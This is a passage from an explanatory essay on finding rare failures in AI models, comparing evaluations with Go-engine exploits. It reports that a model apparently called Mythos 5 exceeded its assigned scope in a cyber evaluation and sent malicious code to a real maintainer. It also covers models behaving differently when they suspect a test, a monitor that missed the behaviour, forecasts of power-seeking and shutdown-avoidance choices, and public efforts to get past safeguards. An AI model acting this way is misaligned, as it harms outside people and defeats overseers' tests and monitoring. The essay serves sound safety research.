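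AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. When a model works on a long task, the software around it periodically replaces the growing record with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then did one of two things:

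1. They let the model carry on with the task. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.
2. They asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the task allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it carried on with the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

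Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would do harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Even so, a pre-release test made up of questions could make a model look much safer than it is during a long task.

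Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shaped its conclusions. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human maintainers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons of this kind more often than any other model they compared, including less capable ones, and every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

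This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, and they relied on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its choices.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

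| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

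The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult. It might attack more often if the attack were easier or the model were more capable. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

### When a model suspects a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, whereas KataGo plays the same moves against a researcher as against a customer.

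The newer Claude models behaved far better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time, much less often than the newer models.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and separating their effects would require scenarios that the newer models do not recognise as tests, or good records of how they behave in real work.

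In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that believes its actions affect no real people may attack more readily than it would in real life, so the 32% attack rate could be too high.

In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

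### Failures too rare to see in a test

Mythos 5's behaviour was common under AISI's conditions. Other failures may be so rare that no test of practical size would reveal them, and yet occur constantly once millions of people use a model. As with lost games, if each query has probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one in $n$ queries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a model fails once in a million queries. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the failure, compared with 63% for a million queries and over 99% for five million. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent one query a week, the model would fail about 500 times a week.

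A model that answers 10,000 test queries without a failure could still fail about 150,000 times in 500 million queries, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. Their method uses the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small probability $p_i$ of getting a harmful one. Testers can estimate this by asking many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. The chance of at least one failure then becomes

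$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the researchers found that it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor.

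Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance ($10^{-6}$) of causing a failure, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about −2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000 (a chance of about 1 in 460) and −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000 (about 1 in 60). A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem even though every answer in the test was harmless.

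In the first experiment, the researchers generated queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information and forecast the highest probability that any one query would produce a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest.

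A second experiment forecast misaligned choices. Developers often give a model standing instructions for a particular job, and some instructions may make it more likely to seek power or avoid being switched off. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions and gave the model questions that offered a choice of two actions. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where the small test had produced no misaligned choice, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

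They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident are a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries, only in greater numbers. An attacker who studies the model and changes approach breaks this assumption. In Go, a forecast based on KataGo's ten worst positions from ordinary games would probably have predicted failures in complicated fights but not those involving ring-shaped groups. Training an adversary can find failures that a forecast misses, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can also find failures too rare to matter, or miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. Forecasting seems most useful for predicting failures in ordinary use and those caused by attackers who do not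 adapt.

### Bounties, staged release and monitoring

Unlike OpenAI's Dota 2 Arena, a bounty pays outsiders for finding a failure, which gives skilled people a reason to keep trying. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to defeat a prototype of its safeguards, and within about a week four people had passed all eight stages of the challenge. In an earlier two-month bounty programme, invited testers found no single method that worked on every question. The two versions of the safeguards differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it resembles the contrast between a showmatch against invited players and the Arena, which was open to the public.

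In the September system card, Anthropic reported no evidence of a way past Fable 5.1's safeguards in the most severe category. A better search might still find one, as with adversaries in Go.

Developers also release models in stages. When Fable 5 went on general sale, its safeguards passed queries on some sensitive topics to an older model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5 only to selected partners. By November, organisations could apply for access to its successor through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

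Staged release limits the damage if something goes wrong. But it also means fewer people who could find problems, and most of them want to get work done. Like the professionals who studied with KataGo, a security team busy repairing its own systems may have little reason to look for strange behaviour.

Language models differ most from downloadable game programs in how they can be monitored after release. KataGo's developers cannot see what happens on other people's computers, but companies that run models on their own servers can examine how people use them. According to Spokes Wiki, Anthropic keeps Mythos-class traffic for 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy problem within a weekend of monitoring, after missing it during weeks or months of development.

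Monitors also miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. In July, general network security caught the problem by detecting unusual data transfers. AISI had no system for monitoring that evaluation as it ran, and has since begun to introduce one. It is also restricting internet access and checking that models can solve each task in the intended way.

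### Why a failure is harder to settle than a lost game

People don't always agree on what counts as a failure by a language model, whereas anyone who knew the rules of Go could see who had won when Pelrine captured KataGo's ring. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version, and OpenAI overruled them. Even the July incident needed interpretation, because the model had been assigned to break into systems, and its failure was that it attacked the wrong ones.

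A language model is also easier to change after release than a frozen game program. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o for everyone within days, while people who had downloaded an old version of KataGo could keep using it with its weakness. But a quick correction may stop only the known form of a problem, as the repairs to KataGo did. Every update also makes earlier test results less reliable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

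When a company keeps a model for internal use, members of the public cannot discover its failures or compare notes about them. Finding failures depends on the company's own staff and monitoring, and on any outsiders it invites. Anthropic noticed the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview in this way. A model used only internally can still affect people outside the company. AISI warns that capable agents may cause harm by exceeding their authority in internal research, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted was not one of its users.
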